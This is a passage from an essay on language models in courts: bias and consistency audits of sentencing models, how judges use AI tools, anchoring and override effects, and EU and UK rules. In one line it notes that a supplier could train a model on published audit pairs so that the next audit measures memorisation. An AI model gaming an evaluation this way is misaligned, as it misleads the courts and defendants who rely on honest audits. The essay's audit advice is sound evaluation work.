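Training a model on artificial examples can leave it unreliable on other cases. One model was trained to recognise innocence using real Chinese cases that its developers had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. It convicted 9% of innocent defendants in cases of the kind it had trained on, 48% in similar rewritten cases from another Chinese dataset, and 83% in Jeong and Lee's South Korean judgments. Jeong and Lee conclude that the model had learned to detect signs that a case had been rewritten, and the rise to 48% supports them. Differences in South Korean law and language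 may explain some of the further rise to 83%, because the model also convicted only half of the guilty defendants in those judgments.

Trigger sentences such as "Defendant is female" can cause the same failure, because a model trained on JudiFair's pairs could learn to ignore that exact sentence and still react to a woman's name.

### An audit that a court could run

A correction can improve one measure and worsen another, so a court has to test for all three failures before and after applying it. JustEva, the toolkit for running the JudiFair tests, is a reasonable place to start. Xue and colleagues designed it so that the user only has to choose a model. The toolkit then sends the altered cases to that model through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, and reports the model's inconsistency and how many labels show bias or unequal errors.

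*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) points out that JudiFair covers only Chinese law, so a court elsewhere would need other cases. The court should make legally equivalent pairs from its own burglaries, assaults or tenancy disputes, and have lawyers check for each type of case that the changed fact is irrelevant. Some pairs should use names or dialect instead of a label, and some should change only the wording or the order of the arguments. JustEva accepts a user's own data, including answers from a model that runs on the user's own computers, which matters if the files are confidential. The court should also test its whole system, with the prompt, redaction and search that judges will use, because the model may behave quite differently without them.

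JustEva doesn't repeat runs of the same version of a case, so its inconsistency score includes random variation. Running every version at least twice would fix that, but a limited number of runs must then be divided between cases and repeats. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) recommends a roughly even split for measuring self-consistency, which for 10,000 runs means about 100 cases with 100 runs each. Measuring bias requires a different split, because the size of the bias varies between cases and repeating a few cases can't show that variation. Suppose repeated answers have a standard deviation of 4 months, and the effect of ethnicity has a standard deviation of 3 months across cases. With 3,000 runs, the margin of error on the average effect is as follows:

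| Burglary files | Runs of each version | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 1.1 months |
| 300 | 5 | 0.44 months |
| 750 | 2 | 0.36 months |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.32 months |

Two runs on 750 files are nearly as precise as one run on 1,500, and they also provide the baseline. Small courts would probably have to pool their files to get that many.

The result should be an effect with an interval, such as "group B gets 0.9 months more, give or take 0.4". JustEva's regressions estimate such effects, but its headline figures count only the labels with statistically significant effects. The court should decide beforehand how large a shift it would tolerate. If the limit is 1 month, a result of 0.3 months, give or take 1.1, does not pass even though it isn't statistically significant, because the true shift could be 1.4 months.

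JustEva's test for unequal errors would miss those of the hypothetical blunt model, so the court should also compare errors for real defendants from each group, within the same type of crime. Past sentences are the easiest reference for measuring these errors, but they may themselves be biased. For a smaller sample, several judges could each sentence the same redacted files, and the average sentence for each file would depend less on any one judge's habits.

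All of these tests have to be repeated whenever the supplier updates the model or the court changes its prompt. The court should keep part of its test set secret and replace some of the pairs each time. Otherwise a supplier could train the model on the published pairs, and the next audit would measure how well the model had memorized them.

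## When a judge sees the model's answer

Auditing a model can't show what sentence a burglar will get, because a judge reads the model's answer and then decides. If the model adds 2 months for a burglar from group B, the judge may remove them, keep them or add more. A model also has far fewer chances to affect a sentence when a court uses it only to transcribe hearings than when a court asks it to draft a judgment.

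### What courts use in late 2026

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation. Five months later, a tax tribunal judge became the first judge there to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge had it summarise the parties' documents but made all the evaluative judgments personally. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, describes other uses, such as finding contradictions in a draft judgment or checking whether details scattered through an anonymised judgment could together identify someone. Scotland's court service does not use AI for judicial decisions and is not considering it.

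Of the US federal judges in a random-sample survey, 60% use at least one AI tool, according to The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026). They use them for work such as legal research and drafting, though few do so daily.

JudgeGPT is an assistant built for trial judges in Pakistan. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and searches about 129,000 court rulings and laws, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. For each question, it picks the ten most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations.

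According to Sargeant, a field study by Liu and Li (2024) found that the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, were the first in the world to use language models routinely to write the reasoning in judgments, in almost all types of civil case. The judge decides first, the model drafts reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them.

In all these accounts, judges use the tools to summarise, search, check or draft, not to propose an outcome. But a chatbot that can summarise a burglary file can also suggest a sentence, and a judge could ask for one without anyone else knowing.

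### Few published evaluations

Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, 27 of them in live use. Only 7 have a public evaluation, and an evaluation of one more is in progress. Agencies and companies may have tested some of the tools privately. Government bodies ran three of the public evaluations on government tools, and a vendor commissioned another, so not all of them are independent.

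Most evaluations asked whether staff saved time and liked the output. Sargeant found no UK study of how AI-assisted processes affect the people whose cases they handle, or of whether the effects differ between groups. The 12 tools in courts and tribunals mostly do jobs such as transcription and scheduling, and a lack of testing is less worrying for scheduling than it would be for sentencing.

Members of the public seem to dislike even modest uses of AI. In an experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), which Sargeant summarises, 1,186 people in the UK read about an appeal to a social security tribunal. When the description said that AI summarised the papers for the judge, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary process. In a second experiment, about AI summaries of the hearing, the figures were 14.5% and 23.3%. Agreement was lower with AI in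 both experiments, but the results for the ordinary process differ so much that the two figures may not count the same answers.

None of these people were describing a case of their own, and a process can seem unfair without being unfair. A survey of 2,246 Kenyans, by contrast, found no significant difference in how legitimate a judge's decision seemed when the legal analysis came from an AI clerk instead of a human one.

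### How a model's bias can reach the sentence

A judge who sees a number before deciding may drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that any single answer can have this effect, even a random one. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the title of the cited paper includes the phrase "no precedent effects".

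Suppose a judge would give any burglar like ours 20 months, and moves a third of the way towards whatever the model recommends. The model recommends 24 months for group A and 27 for group B. The judge then gives about 21.3 and 22.3 months. In general, if *w* is the share of the distance that the judge moves,

gap in the judge's sentences = *w* × gap in the model's recommendations

The judge has reduced the model's bias from 3 months to 1 and can truthfully say they disagreed with the model both times, but there would have been no gap without the model.

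The Shenzhen judges avoid this problem by deciding before the model writes anything. But the model's draft then always supports the decision they have already made, and Liu and Li call the possible result "echoes of bias". A judge who has to write out the reasons may discover that they don't justify the decision, and Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a judge who skips this step is really deciding. If the judge was too harsh on the burglar because of his ethnicity, even a model with no bias of its own can do harm by supplying respectable grounds for the extra months.

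A model's summaries can also omit important facts more often for one group than another. Suppose that repaying the victim takes 6 months off a burglar's sentence, and that the summaries omit the repayment in 5% of group A's files and 10% of group B's. If the judge relies on the summary, the average gap between the groups is only 0.3 months, but five more burglars in every hundred serve an extra 6 months in group B than in group A. A test that compares the model's recommended sentences would miss this, because the model only wrote summaries. Nielsen and colleagues suggest keeping the whole document on the screen and highlighting the important parts, so that the judge can still come across the repayment.

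Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, as Judge Newsom did in the trampoline case. This only partly fits the Shenzhen judges, who found their system most useful for moderately complex cases, because they already had good templates for simple ones and the model wasn't good enough for the hardest. But they were using it to draft reasons, and a judge who wants help making up her mind may behave differently. If Nielsen and colleagues are right, a consistency score measured on ordinary burglary cases would overstate how consistent models are in the cases where judges use them, because models' answers vary most on close questions.

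To address that, they propose showing several answers side by side, with the differences marked. This would reveal inconsistent answers but not bias, because every answer would be based on the same file, with the same ethnicity in it. To reveal bias, the screen would also have to show what the model recommends when the ethnicity in the file is changed.

### Which recommendations judges override

Judges can change the gap between groups by choosing which of a model's recommendations to follow. Suppose a model recommends prison for 40% of burglars when their files name group A, and for 50% when the same files name group B. The judges accept every recommendation against prison but override some of those for it.

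| Prison recommendations that judges override | Group A sent to prison | Group B sent to prison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% in both groups | 32% | 40% | 8 points |
| 30% for A, 10% for B | 28% | 45% | 17 points |
| 10% for A, 30% for B | 36% | 35% | −1 point |

If the groups are the same size, judges override between 8.5% and 9.5% of all recommendations in each of the last three rows. A court that recorded only how often its judges disagreed with the model couldn't tell which judges removed nearly all of the bias and which made it much worse.

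An unbiased model does not prevent this. If it recommended prison for 40% of each group and judges overrode it as in the third row, 28% of group A and 36% of group B would go to prison. The court would treat the groups differently even though the model would pass every test in an audit.

### What happened when judges got advice

Most research on judges and algorithmic advice concerns risk scores such as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this work and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode the scores, and there is little evidence on when overriding them made decisions better or worse.

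The scores were only moderately predictive. In an earlier review, six pretrial tools gave a person who reoffended a higher score than one who didn't about 64% to 73% of the time.

Judges had a decent reason to override these tools, because they knew things that the score didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. They point out that judges also respond to cues that carry little information, such as a defendant's demeanour. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10% of judges predicted reoffending better than the tool did, so most overrides probably didn't improve the predictions. (They may still have been right for other reasons, since a sentence also has purposes such as deterrence and punishment.)

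Judges may not disregard language models as readily as they do numerical scores. A language model can read the whole file, including evidence of remorse, and give reasons for its answer. The judge then has less information that the model lacks to justify an override, and has to find a flaw in several paragraphs of plausible reasoning instead of disagreeing with a number.

The largest experiment with a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who got it with the general course.

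Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of trained users resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, a gain of 6.3% on the average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, which they take as a sign that quality did not suffer. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is not strong. A litigant may be less likely to appeal against a well-written judgment even if it is wrong, and a litigant who lost because of a hidden bias cannot know there are grounds for appeal.

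They also looked for bias in the judgments. Judges who had JudgeGPT produced more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, but their language showed little sign of a systematic change in gender or pro-Muslim bias. This is mildly reassuring, but wording is a poor guide to outcomes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, the explanations never mentioned sexual orientation, even though it had changed the sentencing.

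The tool probably also had less influence because the judges mostly asked it to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The specific training steered them towards using it to improve and summarise text and away from asking it open-ended legal questions. An experiment in which judges asked the tool what sentence to impose might have had a different result.

Whether human review shrinks, preserves or widens the differences between groups therefore remains an open question for language models. Answering it would require a court to randomise which cases come with the model's output, record the outcomes for each group and calculate

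change in gap = (group B − group A, with the model) − (group B − group A, without it)

If burglary sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months, the court would need about 550 defendants in each of the four combinations, or 2,200 in all, for a margin of error of 2 months. A margin of 1 month would require nearly 9,000 in all. Cases before the same judge tend to resemble each other, so a real experiment would need somewhat more. By the Pakistani estimates, an average district there resolves about 29,000 cases of all kinds a year, so several districts could probably supply enough defendants.

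### Rules that require evidence and rules that require a human

The EU's AI Act requires more than human oversight for AI it classifies as "high-risk", which includes AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, justifies this classification by the risk of "biases, errors and opacity" and mentions the right to a fair trial. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the European Commission's examples of AI that counts as high-risk in this area.

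| High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning from the facts and the law | Improving the style of a judgment that the judge has written |
| Drafting decisions in small claims | Transcribing hearings |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching for case law by keyword |
| Suggesting text for a decision from the outcomes of similar cases | Building a timeline from the evidence |

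The category covers anything that proposes an outcome, and probably a system like Shenzhen's too. Its boundary is less convincing for tools that organise the facts. A timeline that leaves out the day the burglar repaid his victim could lengthen his sentence, but the AI Act Service Desk treats timelines as only organising the facts. Transcription software may fall into the category if it also summarises or selects the key arguments.

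None of the European Union's high-risk duties apply to court tools yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Tools already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

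Once they do, suppliers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Suppliers will need evidence that they meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't prescribe counterfactual prompts, a repeat baseline or a maximum gap between groups. A system could also perform consistently, in the sense of keeping the same accuracy, while giving different answers to the same file. How demanding the requirements are in practice will depend largely on the missing standards.

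The 2026 regulation also removes an obstacle to testing. To compare errors for real defendants, a court needs to know their ethnicity or religion, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Suppliers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the regulation extends this permission to the systems' users. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain a system's documentation through the regulator, so a litigant who suspects bias can complain to them.

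The Act requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This awareness may help a judge read a draft more sceptically, but she still won't know whether the proposed sentence would have been 2 months shorter for someone from group A.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales relies mainly on judges reading the documents themselves. It doesn't require a court to show that a tool treats groups equally or gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Sargeant notes that policy there treats human oversight as the main safeguard, yet no evaluation of a UK tool has checked whether the oversight works. Developers describe human review of the output for 17 of the 45 tools and no such review for 10, and their position on the other 18 is unclear.

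Pakistan's Supreme Court similarly called for guidelines under which AI serves "only as a facilitative tool" and never compromises the judge's autonomy, according to Geo News' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict*. The Daily Times reported that the judgment also warns against automation bias.

Fair-trial rights could provide some of the protection that these rules don't. Sargeant cites interviews with 20 German judges, who argued that their duty to give reasons, and the parties' right to understand and challenge those reasons, put constitutional limits on opaque tools. A party can use that right to challenge a model's role only if the judge discloses having used one. Even then, the stated reasons may be sound, as they were when models reached opposite decisions on the same appeal.

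### Suing a judge for relying on AI

An American lawsuit tested whether a litigant can sue a judge for delegating a decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, who had a family law case before Nevada state judge Mari Parlade, alleged that she had relied on AI to write her rulings, according to the *Order to Show Cause* from the US District Court for the District of Nevada. American judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, even when they make errors or act with malice. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a "judicial act", and that a judge who delegates the whole decision acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". If either argument had succeeded, Parlade would have lost her immunity.

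The federal court rejected both on 12 August 2026, according to *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026). The court decided whether the act was judicial by looking at the kind of act, not at how the judge had performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about a case before Parlade, and nobody alleged that she had acted outside her chambers. The court dismissed the lawsuit permanently.

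Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the ruling leaves open both whether Parlade used AI and whether doing so would be lawful. The ruling is therefore not an approval of judges using AI in this way. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she used it.

The ruling can be appealed even though immunity protects the judge from a lawsuit. To show on appeal that a model added months to his sentence because of his ethnicity, the burglar would need the prompt, the output and the name of the model. He would then have to run the file through the model again many times, changing only his ethnicity.
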